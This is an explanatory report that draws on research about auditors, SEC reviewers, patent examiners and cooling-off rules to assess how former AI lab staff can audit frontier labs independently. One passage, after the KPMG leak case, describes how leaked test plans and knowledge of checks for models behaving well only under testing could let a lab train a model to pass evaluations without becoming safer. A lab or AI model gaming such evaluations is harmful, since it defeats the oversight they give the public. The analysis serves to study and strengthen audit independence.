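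The outcome measures capture audit quality only indirectly. The quality of published accounts depends on how well the company prepared them and how well the auditor checked them, and hiring a former auditor can affect both. Suppose a finance chief who never worked at the audit firm makes ten serious errors and the auditor catches six, so four reach investors. A finance chief who came from the audit firm makes only six, but former colleagues check the work less carefully and catch three, so three reach investors. A study of misstatements would show that the accounts improved, but not that the audit got worse, catching half of the errors instead of 60%.

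Sarbanes-Oxley also changed the law between the periods studied. The American studies above that found harm all used data from before it, while Christensen and colleagues found benefits using data from after it. They also cite a 2015 study by Dhaliwal and colleagues that found no consistent evidence that former auditors in management damaged auditors' independence after the law changed.

Geiger and his co-authors found little sign of harm even before Sarbanes-Oxley, which weakens the case that the law solved the problem. The law also created a regulator to inspect audit firms, put audit committees in charge of hiring them, and imposed a waiting period that kept most of the quickest moves from auditor to client out of later studies. Arthur Andersen's collapse in the same year must have frightened the remaining firms too, and the studies can't separate the effects of these changes.

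### Which findings hold up

The most reliable findings are about dismissals and fees, because researchers can observe them directly instead of inferring them from accruals. A company with a former partner on its audit committee tends to keep that partner's old firm but doesn't pay it extra. Earlier studies by Lennox and Park and by Dhaliwal and colleagues found that companies also tend to choose an audit firm that their managers once worked for. There is weaker evidence that audit committee members have the same effect on the choice of a new firm. Christensen and colleagues found this effect only for former KPMG partners.

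Old ties therefore affect how people treat a former employer, even after they go to work for its client. But companies may keep a familiar auditor for good reasons, so these findings don't show that the audits got worse.

When companies hire their auditors, their accounts do not usually get much worse. The study of 3,176 hires should have shown a large effect of that kind, and it didn't. Christensen and colleagues found some evidence that former auditors improve the accounts, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the former partner and how much from the sort of company that appoints one.

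The findings of harm from the 1990s are stronger than the later studies might suggest. Menon and Williams looked at accruals and Lennox looked at audit opinions, so an error in the accruals model can't explain both results. Selection might, but it would have to make companies look worse on accruals and better on audit opinions. Most plausibly, some auditors were lenient with former colleagues, at least under the weaker rules of the time, but not often or badly enough to show up in every sample.

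*An examination of the influence of mutual CFO/audit firm tenure* (2021) suggests that a long relationship can weaken an audit even if nobody changes jobs. It reports lower audit quality, including larger abnormal accruals, where the finance chief and the audit firm had worked together for longer. The selection problem that Zhou and colleagues describe could affect this result too. If the result is right, researchers who sort executives only by their previous employer will miss part of the familiarity threat, because a finance chief who never worked for the audit firm can become just as close to its staff after ten years of audits.

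## Does the research on financial auditors apply to lab staff who become auditors?

The research applies only in part. Most of the accounting studies follow auditors who went to work for a client, while lab staff who become auditors move the other way. This difference removes some of the dangers that accountants worry about and adds one that their studies barely cover.

### What changes with the direction

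A lab engineer who joins an evaluator can help the audit by sharing what they know about the lab's weak points. By contrast, a dishonest finance chief who came from the auditor could use what he knows about its tests to hide things from it. If some of the harm in the accounting data from the 1990s came from clients who knew the audit plan, we shouldn't expect that part of the harm when lab staff become auditors.

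The alumni effect still applies, but to fewer of the auditors. On an AI audit team with one former lab employee, only she has old friends at the lab, and the others can overrule her, which should reduce the risk. But her teammates may defer to her because only she has seen the lab's systems in use. If she tells them that a monitor works well, they may not check it, and if she leads the audit, she can leave the monitor out altogether.

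An auditor's former rank at the lab probably matters too. A former junior researcher may find it hard to press an executive who used to decide their pay. Someone who led a team might get unusually frank answers from people who once reported to them.

The accounting studies barely cover the danger of self-review. An auditor who becomes a finance chief prepares next year's accounts and doesn't audit anything, although he may be reluctant to reopen old accounts he approved as an auditor. So we can't learn from research on finance chiefs how well a lab engineer would judge a system she designed.

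A finance chief's pay also gives them a stake in the client. Someone who leaves a lab loses that stake unless they kept shares, but the hope of a future job remains. In accounting, that hope mainly affects auditors still at the audit firm, whereas a former lab employee may want to return to the company they are auditing.

The closest parallel in the accounting research is a former audit partner who joins a client's audit committee, because that person then oversees their old firm. Christensen and colleagues found fewer misstatements at companies with such a committee member, but committee members, unlike auditors, don't search the files themselves.

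### Examiners who came from the industry

There is very little direct evidence on client-to-auditor moves. Three studies come fairly close, but none tests how well people audit a former employer.

The best study concerns SEC accountants who read companies' published accounts and write to the companies with questions. Most of them used to work for one of the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit most American public companies. A reviewer who came from Deloitte may therefore have to review accounts that Deloitte approved.

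In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) used freedom-of-information requests to collect the work histories of more than 250 SEC accountants, and matched them to over 19,000 reviews. They then looked at accounts that certainly contained an error, because the company later corrected it. Teams in which no reviewer had worked for the firm that audited the accounts caught the error 32 percent of the time, according to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. Teams that included a former employee of that firm caught it only 16 to 19 percent of the time, depending on team size.

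That is a drop of 41 to 50 percent. The 2024 working paper reported a smaller but still large drop of about 30 percent.

Connected reviewers were less likely to ask about the part of the accounts that was wrong. When they did ask, the company was less likely to correct its accounts. In DeAngelo's terms, the old tie seems to have hurt both the search for problems and the follow-up when a reviewer raised one. Toynbee points out in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that these reviewers had no financial incentive and no continuing relationship with the company or its auditor. Toynbee suspects that they didn't notice they were being lenient.

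The study measures the effect of a tie to one firm, not of having worked in the industry. About 76 percent of the reviewers had a Big Four background, so many of the unconnected reviewers had presumably worked for a rival. Much of the comparison is therefore between, say, a former Deloitte accountant and a former KPMG accountant who are both reviewing Deloitte's clients. Applied to AI, the result is a reason to send former OpenAI staff to audit Anthropic and former Anthropic staff to audit OpenAI, but not a reason to avoid hiring from the labs.

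The effect could be stronger or weaker for lab staff. They would be examining their old employer, whereas the SEC's reviewers were examining their old employers' clients, so loyalty might do more harm. But a former Anthropic engineer knows far more about Anthropic than a former Deloitte accountant knows about most of the companies that Deloitte audits. If loyalty halved the share of problems such an engineer caught, inside knowledge would have to double what they could otherwise find to make up for it, which seems possible soon after they leave.

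McCombs School of Business reports that the bias was strongest in reviewers' first three to five years at the SEC before it began to taper off. Knowledge of a frontier lab's systems probably goes out of date much faster than that, so a former employee could spend several years as an auditor with most of the bias and little of the useful knowledge.

Kubic and colleagues found that the effect was weaker among reviewers who had worked somewhere else between the audit firm and the SEC. There is little evidence about the most recent ties, because reviewers had only a 3 percent chance of being assigned one of their old firm's clients in their first year, compared with 25 percent in their second. The sample also leaves out errors that nobody discovered, and SEC managers may have assigned different kinds of companies to connected reviewers than to others.

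deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, found no such effect among the SEC's trial lawyers. They judged how tough the lawyers were by the damages they won, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether they charged the company's chief executive personally. The researchers could trace earlier careers in 195 instances of a lawyer working on a case. In 141 of them the lawyer had come from a private law firm, and in 100 of those the firm had defended clients against the SEC. None of the three measures differed significantly between these lawyers and the rest.

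The study covered so few cases that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also didn't test what happened when lawyers faced their own former firms, which is the comparison that matters most here. And trial lawyers have less room for quiet leniency than someone reviewing accounts, because the study covers only their work after the SEC has filed charges, when a court is overseeing the case.

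The third study, *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), examined the attitudes of Australian nursing-home inspectors. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes to enforcement. But identifying with the industry, or sympathising with nursing homes that struggled to meet the standards, was associated with wanting an industry job in future rather than with having had one. None of this did much to explain how tough the inspectors were in practice.

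That last result suggests that asking applicants how they feel about their old lab, whether in an interview or a questionnaire, may reveal very little about how they would audit. The study concludes that leniency depends more on the situation than on a person's background, and that restricting movement between regulator and industry is a flawed policy. The evidence on the SEC's accountants is hard to reconcile with the strong form of that view, because their background was clearly associated with weaker reviews. But it mattered when they reviewed their old firm's clients, so the effect depended on the assignment as well as the person.

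### Examiners who hope for a job

Researchers have studied auditors who later join a client more than they have studied client staff who become auditors. The work on auditors who join clients is still relevant to former lab staff who hope to return.

deHaan and colleagues test two explanations of how the prospect of a job affects an examiner. In the first, which they call "rent seeking", the examiner goes easy on a company in the hope that it will hire them. In the second, which they call "human capital", employers want people who are good at the work, so an ambitious examiner will be tougher and more careful in order to show skill.

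Evidence on lawyers who left the SEC mostly supports the skill explanation. The study covers 336 lawyers and 284 civil cases over false accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers left for private law firms, and those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been the toughest prosecutors. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined firms in the middle of the range of such firms, the cases of those who joined firms in the top quarter had 28 percent higher damages. They were also about 7 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and about 7 percent more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

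There were some exceptions. For example, damages were lower when the defending law firms employed more former SEC lawyers, and lawyers in their last year at the SEC were less likely to charge a chief executive. Favours would be easiest to see in cases against a lawyer's future employer, but deHaan and colleagues found no lawyer who had joined a firm after prosecuting a case against it. The study therefore can't show how people treat the employer they are about to join. It also can't detect favours done before the SEC filed charges, such as dropping an investigation.

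Credit analysts provide a better test, because they often do join companies whose debt they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, compared analysts' ratings with those from other agencies. Before changing jobs, analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but showed no sign of inflating those of other companies they rated. The inflation was modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in ratings. The inflated ratings also became less informative about the companies' credit quality.

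Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings of securitised debt, such as mortgage-backed bonds, issued between 2000 and 2009. Accuracy is easier to measure here than in most audits because a separate team at Moody's later revised the ratings, and a rating that needed a big revision was probably wrong. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78 percent more likely to be hired by a prestigious investment bank that sold such debt.

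Banks might have picked the most talented analysts, so to separate effort from talent, Kempf looked at how the same analyst's accuracy changed when the chance of a bank job rose, for instance because banks started hiring more. A rise of one standard deviation in that chance improved accuracy by 38 to 44 percent. The prospect of a better job seems to have made analysts work considerably harder.

But Kempf also found favouritism. Rating one bank's deals generously raised an analyst's chance of a job at that bank, although being generous in general didn't help analysts get hired. According to the economics site ProMarket, analysts also became less accurate in rating their future employers' securities during their last year at Moody's.

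The strongest evidence of favours to future employers comes from patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, analysed just over a million applications to the US patent office. Law firms file most applications for inventors, and they like to hire former patent examiners, usually for much more than the government pays. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners couldn't have done this by choosing easy applications from those firms, because the office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical unit.

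Examiners were also lenient towards firms that never hired them but were in the same area as the firm that did. At least half of the extra leniency extended to these neighbours. The researchers think examiners were trying to please, or at least not annoy, any firm they might want to work for. In support of this, leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left were also more lenient to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working, while those who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference.

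The leniency seems to have let weaker patents through. Other inventors cited patents 21 to 27 percent less often if the examiner later joined the firm that filed them.

These studies conflict less than they seem to. An examiner can do excellent work in general and still be lenient toward the one company they hope to join, and Kempf found both patterns among analysts at a single agency. Which pattern is stronger may also depend on how easily employers can see good work. A bank can check whether an analyst's ratings prove accurate, and a law firm can see what a prosecutor wins in court. Patent examiners make many small decisions that few people look at, so they get little credit for being strict. None of the four studies tests this idea, but it would explain why the patent examiners look worst.

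AI auditing has features of both. Labs see an auditor's technical work up close, so an auditor who hopes to be hired by a lab might be tougher on its software. The same auditor might be softer on its management, because executives are unlikely to be impressed by a finding that they overruled their safety team.

Auditors favouring a possible employer is more of a worry in AI because there are so few frontier labs. An accurate analyst at Moody's could impress several banks without favouring any of them, but an AI auditor who wants to work at a frontier lab will often be auditing a possible employer. Patent examiners' leniency extended well beyond the firms that hired them. An auditor who wants to return to a particular lab is in roughly the same position as the credit analysts who inflated their future employers' ratings. None of the studies separates out examiners who had previously worked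 for the company they assessed, so we don't know whether hoping to return has a stronger effect than hoping to join for the first time.

### Inspectors who joined the firms they inspected

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created, inspects the work of American audit firms. People move between the board and the firms in both directions. POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, an investigation by a Washington watchdog group, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate that more than 40 percent of the PCAOB's employees in November 2019 had worked for a Big Four firm. Large audit firms have also hired many of the board's staff, especially since 2010.

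Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex (2024), in *Does audit firm hiring of former PCAOB personnel improve audit quality?*, found that clients of firms that hired former PCAOB staff had to correct their accounts less often (George Mason University, *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?*). Among clients at higher risk of misstating their accounts, abnormal accruals were also smaller, and the auditors' opinions on internal controls were more accurate. Those clients also paid higher fees, which the researchers count as another sign of quality, although clients may disagree.

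Practitioners told the researchers that inspectors see many audit teams' methods and learn what tends to go wrong. An audit partner who has spent a whole career at one firm may know only that firm's methods and a handful of clients. An engineer who has spent six years at one lab is more like the partner than the inspector. For AI, this favours hiring people who have worked at several labs, or evaluators who have already audited several.

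The recruits generally had no old ties to the companies their new firm audited, so the study mostly separates the effect of expertise from that of familiarity. The benefit of expertise is still uncertain. *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB* (2022) found that firms hired more PCAOB staff after bad inspection reports, and that those that hired more had fewer deficiencies in later inspections. But it found no significant link between this hiring and better audits. The recruits may have been teaching firms how to pass inspections. The two studies measured audit quality differently, and it is hard to say which is right.

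A firm can also do better in inspections by learning in advance what the inspectors will look at. In 2014 the PCAOB reported that 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had inspected were deficient. KPMG's leaders wanted better results, and the firm hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB team that inspected it. The SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2018) describes what the SEC alleged happened next.

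Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files onto a personal hard drive, including the list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year. At lunch on his first day at KPMG, a senior partner asked him whether a particular bank was on the list. A few days later, his supervisor asked for the whole list. Sweet thought his position was insecure and wanted his new colleagues to see him as a team player.

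His friend Cynthia Holder, who still worked at the PCAOB and wanted a job at KPMG, sent him a confidential document that May. About two weeks later she recused herself from all work on KPMG. But in June she told Sweet that the board had cancelled one of its planned inspections. KPMG hired her that summer.

The most damaging leak came the following March. Jeffrey Wada, another PCAOB inspector, had just missed a promotion. He no longer worked on KPMG, but he could still open the list of KPMG audits chosen for inspection, and he read 12 names to Holder over the phone. KPMG had already issued its reports on those audits, but its staff could still open the files for 45 days to finish the paperwork. Partners arranged for Sweet and others to review several bank audits again and look for problems before the inspectors arrived.

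KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 to settle charges that it had altered past audit work using stolen information and that its staff had cheated on training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Prosecutors also charged individuals under a law against obtaining property by fraud, but an appeals court ruled in a separate case in 2022 that confidential regulatory information of this kind isn't property. The government then dropped its cases against Wada and a KPMG partner, whom a jury had convicted, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). Courts also threw out the convictions of Holder, Sweet and two others who had pleaded guilty, as Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports, but Holder had already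 served eight months in prison.

The scandal shows how inspectors might leak information, though one case can't establish how often they do. An AI auditor who returns to a lab could know which tests the evaluator plans to run next, and what the evaluator looks for when it suspects that a model is behaving well only because it is being tested. The lab could train its next model to pass those tests, much as KPMG tidied its files, without making the model any safer. Holder passed on news about KPMG despite her recusal, and Wada still had access to the list after his transfer to other work. An evaluator would have the same weakness if it took people off an audit without also removing their access to the files.

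## What do cooling-off rules require, and do they work?

The best-known cooling-off periods apply to auditors who go to work for a client. Lab staff who become auditors move in the opposite direction, and several of the main rules for that move set no waiting period but bar the new auditor from particular audits.

### The rules in each direction

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 contains the American cooling-off rule (U.S. Code). The SEC's more detailed rules cover moves in both directions between audit firms and their clients (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). The European Union's audit directive (2026) sets longer waits at "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. *The effect of companies' employment of their ex-auditors on their Audit Quality* (AlAdwey) gives the British period as two years. ACCA (2026), a London-based professional body, reprints the international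 ethics code for accountants in its handbook.

American officials have separate rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. *Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) covers bank examiners who leave for a bank, and *Personal and business relationships* covers people who join the government from another employer. Outside financial audit, the Institute of Internal Auditors sets standards for people who audit their own organisation, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets them for bodies that certify companies' management systems.

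| Direction | Where it applies | What it forbids | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor to client | US public companies | A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or similar officer recently worked on that audit for the firm | One year before the audit starts |
| Auditor to client | EU | Lead audit partners may not become senior managers or directors of the client | One year, or two at public-interest entities |
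| Auditor to client | UK | Audit partners and team members may not take a management post at the client | Two years |
| Auditor to client | US bank examiners | Senior examiners may not take pay from a bank they examined | One year |
| Client to auditor | US public companies | Former client staff may not work on, or influence, audits of any period when they worked there | None; depends on the period audited |
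| Client to auditor | International ethics code | Former directors, officers and staff with significant influence over the accounts may not join the audit team | The period audited; case by case for earlier service |
| Client to auditor | US federal employees | Staff may not handle a specific matter involving a former employer if a reasonable person would question their impartiality | One year |
| Client to auditor | Internal auditors | Auditors may not assess an activity they used to be responsible for | One year at least |
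| Client to auditor | Certifiers of management systems | People who acted as consultants on a company's system may not help certify it | Two years |

Under the American rule of 2002, an audit firm loses its independence if a client hires a member of the audit team as finance chief too soon, and the client has to find another auditor. The rule doesn't stop the person from taking the job. In an example from Daugherty and Dickins, someone joins the client in December 2007 while still working on that year's audit, and the firm then can't give an opinion on the accounts for 2007 or 2008.

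The wait can be much longer than a year. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, each year's audit starts on the day after the company files its annual report for the year before, and the new executive must have been off the audit team for the 12 months before that date. If a company files its 2025 report on 1 March 2026 and hires a finance chief in mid-December 2026, that person must have left the audit team by the beginning of March 2025, more than 21 months earlier. But the rule covers only jobs that oversee financial reporting, so an audit manager could become the client's head of sales the day after leaving the audit team.

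The rule for bank examiners penalises the person instead. Congress created it in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, as the Federal Register's *One Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) explains. An examiner who breaks it can be fined up to $250,000 and banned from working in banking for up to five years. At the Federal Reserve, it applies to examiners who had lead responsibility for a bank for at least two of their last 12 months in the job. An examiner who hands the bank over to a colleague 11 months before leaving can join it immediately. An evaluator that copied this wording would leave the same gap in its own rule.

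### Counting months, or asking which work is under review

Some rules depend on how many months ago a person left, while others depend on whether the audit covers work from their time there.

Suppose a researcher leaves a lab on 30 June 2027 and joins an auditor the next day. The rule for federal employees would normally keep the researcher off any audit of that lab until 30 June 2028. The SEC's rule would keep the researcher off the audit covering 2027 but not the one covering 2028. Under the SEC's rule, someone who left on 31 December 2027 could start work on the 2028 audit the next day.

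The SEC's rule makes sense if the main danger is self-review, because it stops people from judging accounts they may have helped prepare. It doesn't address friendships, and it relies on a company's accounts dividing neatly into years. The US Labor Department applies much the same test to audits of employee benefit plans, but under the Code of Federal Regulations the former employee must also have completely cut ties with the plan and its sponsor.

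A lab's safety systems have no such dividing line. Suppose an engineer agreed to leave a monitor off during internal tests and then left the lab in December. If the monitor was still off in January, a rule that covered only the audited period would let the engineer judge that decision in the new year's audit.

The international code partly deals with this. It also treats earlier service at the client as a possible threat, for example when an auditor has to evaluate a decision they made while working there. The audit firm should consider what position the person held, how long ago they left and what they will do on the audit. The firm might ask another reviewer to check their work.

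A South African code extends the same approach to assurance work other than financial audits, which makes it a closer match for AI audits. According to Acts Online, the code bars people from the assurance team if they could exert significant influence over the engagement's "subject matter information" during the period under review, because no safeguard would be enough. In an AI audit, that information would include a lab's test results and its records of how well a monitor works.

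The rule for federal employees already applies to lab staff who join the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It covers specific matters, such as a contract or an investigation, but not general policy. A former Anthropic employee would normally have to stay out of an investigation of Anthropic for a year, but could help write testing standards that apply to every lab. If the former employer made an unusual payment before the person entered government, *Extraordinary payments from former employers* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the recusal at two years from the date of payment.

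An agency can waive the one-year recusal if its need for the person's work outweighs doubts about their impartiality. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a new SEC employee who has just left a brokerage. The SEC might not be able to justify letting the employee investigate that brokerage for insider trading, but might let them review one of the brokerage's routine filings. The agency considers, among other factors, how hard it would be to give the work to someone else, which could justify many waivers in a field with few experts.

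The employee's reputation for honesty doesn't count in the decision. This rule makes sense if Moore and colleagues are right that people with a conflict of interest are usually biased without knowing it.

Some rules for examiners are much stricter. The EU directive requires people who govern the public oversight of auditors to have spent three years away from audit firms. Because that rule applies to the people in charge, it is a better guide to how a regulator might treat the head of an AI audit body than to how it might treat a junior tester.

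### Loyalty after two years

In 2018 Michael Favere-Marchesi and Craig Emby of Simon Fraser University published an experiment on whether auditors are still lenient towards a colleague who left two years ago. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, they recruited 140 managers from the Big Four audit firms in the United States and Canada, with an average of about seven years of auditing experience.

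Each manager played a continuing manager on the audit of a medium-sized biotechnology company. The company had goodwill on its books, which is the amount a buyer pays for a business beyond the fair value of its net assets. Goodwill is hard to value, and a company has to write it down if the business turns out to be worth less. The company's finance chief wanted to leave the figure unchanged. The evidence was mixed, but negative enough to make a write-down a real possibility.

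The researchers randomly split the managers into three groups, which differed only in what they learned about the finance chief:

| What the managers learned | Managers | Share who accepted the finance chief's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Was a partner at their own firm until two years ago, and worked with them on this client | 46 | 76% |
| Used to be a partner at another Big Four firm | 48 | 48% |
| Nothing about earlier jobs | 46 | 39% |

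Across the second and third groups, 44 percent of managers accepted the figure. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the first two groups less than 1 percent of the time. But the groups were small, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 9 to 47 percentage points.

Favere-Marchesi told CFO that a wait of one or two years is obviously not enough, that five or ten might be, and that it might be better still to ban audits where a former lead partner holds a top job at the client. The experiment supports only part of this. Every manager in the first group had a colleague who had left two years earlier, so the results don't show whether the effect had already shrunk by then. If 95 percent would have accepted the figure a month after the colleague left, for example, the effect would have shrunk considerably over the two years.

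The first group's finance chief was an old friend who had also been a partner on the same audit, so managers may have deferred to a former boss or reasonably assumed that someone who had audited the company knew what its goodwill was worth. The case had no correct answer, so the managers who accepted the figure were not necessarily wrong. They also faced no penalty for accepting a bad figure, whereas a real auditor who does so can be sued.

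The result applies to former lab staff with some adjustment, because it comes from cases where the person who left is being judged, whereas a former lab employee would be judging the people who stayed. Loyalty could well affect judgment in both situations. But a former employee who leads an audit isn't deferring to an old boss unless that boss is still at the lab.

Making auditors wait before joining a client has another purpose that the experiment didn't test. If auditors can't take a job with the client for a year or two, they have less reason to please it during the audit, and the client has less reason to hint at an offer. The international code also requires audit team members to tell their firm when they start negotiating for a job with the client. For a former lab employee who hopes to return, rules on joining a client may matter more than a wait before the first audit.

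### Evidence from companies under the rules

AlAdwey studied FTSE 100 companies, the largest on the London Stock Exchange, from 2008 to 2018. Hires from the company's auditor made up 14.6 percent of the sample. Companies with such hires had smaller abnormal accruals, counting both those that inflated profits and those that deflated them. The link was strongest when the hires were non-executive directors on the audit committee.

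AlAdwey credits the UK's two-year cooling-off period with part of the benefit. But the rule was in force throughout the decade, so the study has no comparison group of similar companies that could hire without a wait. Its results therefore don't show whether the rule works or was never needed.

The effect of the American one-year rule is hard to isolate because the rule was introduced alongside a new regulator and other reforms. Geiger and colleagues found little sign of harm among companies that hired straight from their auditor before the rule existed. This suggests the rule had little harm to prevent, at least of the kinds that show up in published accounts.

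Some evidence comes from jobs that the American rule mostly doesn't cover. AlAdwey describes a 2015 study by Bird and colleagues of 63,000 accounting employees, including staff below executive level, at large and medium-sized American companies between 2009 and 2013. Companies that employed more people from their own audit firm were less likely to misstate their accounts and had smaller abnormal accruals. Many of these employees could have moved without waiting, since they didn't oversee financial reporting. If quick moves usually did serious damage, some of it might show up here. But the result is weak evidence about senior hires, because junior accountants have much less influence over an audit than a finance chief does.

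None of these studies tested a waiting period for people who move from client to auditor. The closest evidence is Kubic and colleagues' study of SEC accountants, in which the accountants did weaker reviews of their old firm's clients for three to five years before the effect began to fade. If former lab staff are similar, most of the bias would remain after a one-year wait.

### The argument that a fixed period costs too much

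Daugherty and Dickins object that the American rule makes little distinction between trainees and partners, or between auditors who spent a few weeks on the audit and those who spent five years. It also takes no account of how well the company's board supervises its executives. A person who waits a year knows less about the company's current practices by the time they arrive, and that knowledge was the reason for hiring them.

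They would have companies disclose these hires instead, including the person's rank, time at the audit firm and years on the client's audit. Investors could then judge the hires for themselves. The share price might not change at a large company with an independent audit committee, but it might fall at a small company whose chief executive owned 51 percent of the stock. As support, they point out that share prices fall when companies disclose serious weaknesses in their financial controls.

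*An examination of perceptions of auditor independence and financial reporting quality* (Daugherty and Dickins, 2010) tested how people react when a company hires a member of its audit team. Participants thought the auditor about equally independent whether or not the new hire had waited a year. They rated the accounts highest when a company with strong governance had hired without a wait. The experiment measured opinions, not the accuracy of any accounts. But one of the main reasons for a cooling-off rule is to make auditors appear independent, and this evidence suggests that a year's wait does little to achieve that.

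The objection to a uniform period is convincing and applies to AI too, since a policy adviser who spent six months at a lab would need different treatment from an engineer who spent six years there. The case for replacing the rule with disclosure is weaker. Investors punish a bad hire because false accounts cost them money, but much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on other people. A lab's share price might even rise on news that it had hired a lenient auditor.

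How much expertise a cooling-off rule wastes also depends on what former lab staff may do while they wait. A rule that kept them out of all AI auditing for a year would waste much of what they know. A rule like the one for federal employees would waste far less, because a former OpenAI researcher could audit any of the other companies in the White House accord from the first day. METR could likewise have put Benton to work on OpenAI as soon as he arrived from Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues also mention cooling-off periods in evaluators' contracts, but to protect a lab's secrets rather than the auditor's independence.

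### How fast inside knowledge ages

A year is a long time at a frontier lab. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If that pace continues:

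growth in time horizon = 2^(months waited ÷ 3.6)

At about 3.3 doublings a year, the time horizon grows roughly tenfold in one year and roughly a hundredfold in two. Over three years, the low end of the period before the SEC reviewers' bias began to fade, it would grow about a thousandfold.

A former employee who waits two years might therefore have worked with models that could handle half-hour tasks, and return to audit models that can handle 50-hour tasks. A monitor designed to check short exchanges may be useless on an agent that works unattended for days. An auditor who knew exactly where the old monitor failed would have to study the new one almost from scratch.

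But this is only a rough sign of how fast the knowledge ages. Time horizons measure what models can do, mostly on software tasks, not how much a lab has changed, so a tenfold rise doesn't mean that 90 percent of a former employee's knowledge is out of date. Labs can make their models far more capable without changing who approves a release or how staff behave in the week before it. For example, a lab that habitually exempts internal tests from monitoring could still be doing so several generations of models later.

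Inside knowledge can also go out of date faster than the models improve. OpenAI extended its monitoring requirements after the Hugging Face incident to cover the kind of test that had caused it. Anyone who had left the month before would have been wrong about the rules within weeks, even if the models had stayed the same. A reorganisation or a new head of safety could have a similar effect.

Knowledge specific to one lab's systems probably goes out of date within months, and knowledge of how the lab makes decisions within a few years. General skill, such as knowing how large training runs go wrong, should last longest. No one has measured how long any of these last.

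### Whether the ties fade faster than the knowledge

A cooling-off period improves an audit only if the former employee's bias fades faster than their knowledge. In the example from the start, a lab has 100 serious problems. The former employee finds twice as many of them as the outsider but reports a smaller share of what they find, 80 percent if mildly loyal and 40 percent if strongly loyal.

Now suppose that the former employee's advantage in finding problems halves every year, and that the loyalty, measured by how far their reporting rate falls short of the outsider's, halves every three years. The number of problems that reach the reader would be:

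| Auditor | No wait | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly loyal former employee | 48 | 37 | 32 |
| Strongly loyal former employee | 24 | 23 | 23 |
| Outsider | 28 | 28 | 28 |

Under these assumptions, waiting makes the mildly loyal auditor steadily worse and doesn't help the strongly loyal one, who should not do the audit. If loyalty instead halved every six months and the advantage halved every two years, a one-year wait would raise the strongly loyal auditor's total from 24 to about 42. The numbers are invented, but the evidence on SEC reviewers and audit managers suggests that loyalty fades over years, and AI changes so quickly that much of the knowledge probably fades sooner.

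Audit regulators also seem to think that familiarity lasts longer than a year. In the United States, a partner who has led a company's audit for five years cannot lead it again for another five. The FRC, the British audit regulator, has a similar rule for listed companies, and also bars the partner from frequent contact with the client's senior management during the break. A researcher who spent five years sitting beside a lab's safety team probably knows that team better than a visiting audit partner would.

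The contact rule points to a weakness in measuring cooling-off periods in months. A friendship can remain a conflict of interest for as long as the two people have dinner every week, and it may stop being one quickly if they fall out or the friend leaves the lab too. The federal rules allow for this. In one of their examples, an employee tests a jet engine made by a division that the employee's lifelong best friend runs. The rules don't list friendship as a tie, but a reasonable person could still doubt the employee's impartiality, and the rules set no time limit on that concern.

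A cooling-off period only gives a shareholder time to sell. That can help when a lock-up prevents an earlier sale, as it does for most of the stock held by former Anthropic employees this winter. But an auditor who waits two years and keeps the shares has the same stake in the result, or a bigger one if the price has risen. The European Union therefore bars people from auditing a company whose shares they own, however long they have owned them, with an exception for diversified funds. Its directive also covers shares in a related company if they could look like a conflict of interest, so it might bar a former Google DeepMind researcher who owns Alphabet stock from auditing Anthropic.

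Under the FRC's rules, someone who joins an audit firm as a partner may keep a client's shares for a while if no market exists for them, but may not work on that client's audit while holding them. A former OpenAI employee with private stock who became an AI auditor would be in much the same position.

Self-review remains a problem for as long as the lab uses the former employee's work. Suppose an engineer who designed a lab's monitoring system leaves in February. If the lab replaces the system in March, the engineer has little of their own work to defend by April. But if the lab keeps it for four years, they would still be judging their own design long after any cooling-off period in the table has ended.

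## How can an audit use former lab staff and stay independent?

Waiting is a clumsy way to deal with former employees' bias, because much of what they know goes out of date and some of their ties don't fade. An evaluator can also control which labs they audit, what they do on an audit, what they own and who checks their work. Every option has a cost, and people can get around all of them:

| Safeguard | Bias it mainly addresses | Main cost | How someone could evade it |
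|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all former lab staff | Loyalty, shared assumptions, self-review, grievance | The audit loses their inside knowledge | The team phones a former employee for unrecorded advice |
| Make them wait | Loyalty, if it fades quickly | Their knowledge goes out of date | They advise the team informally until the wait ends |
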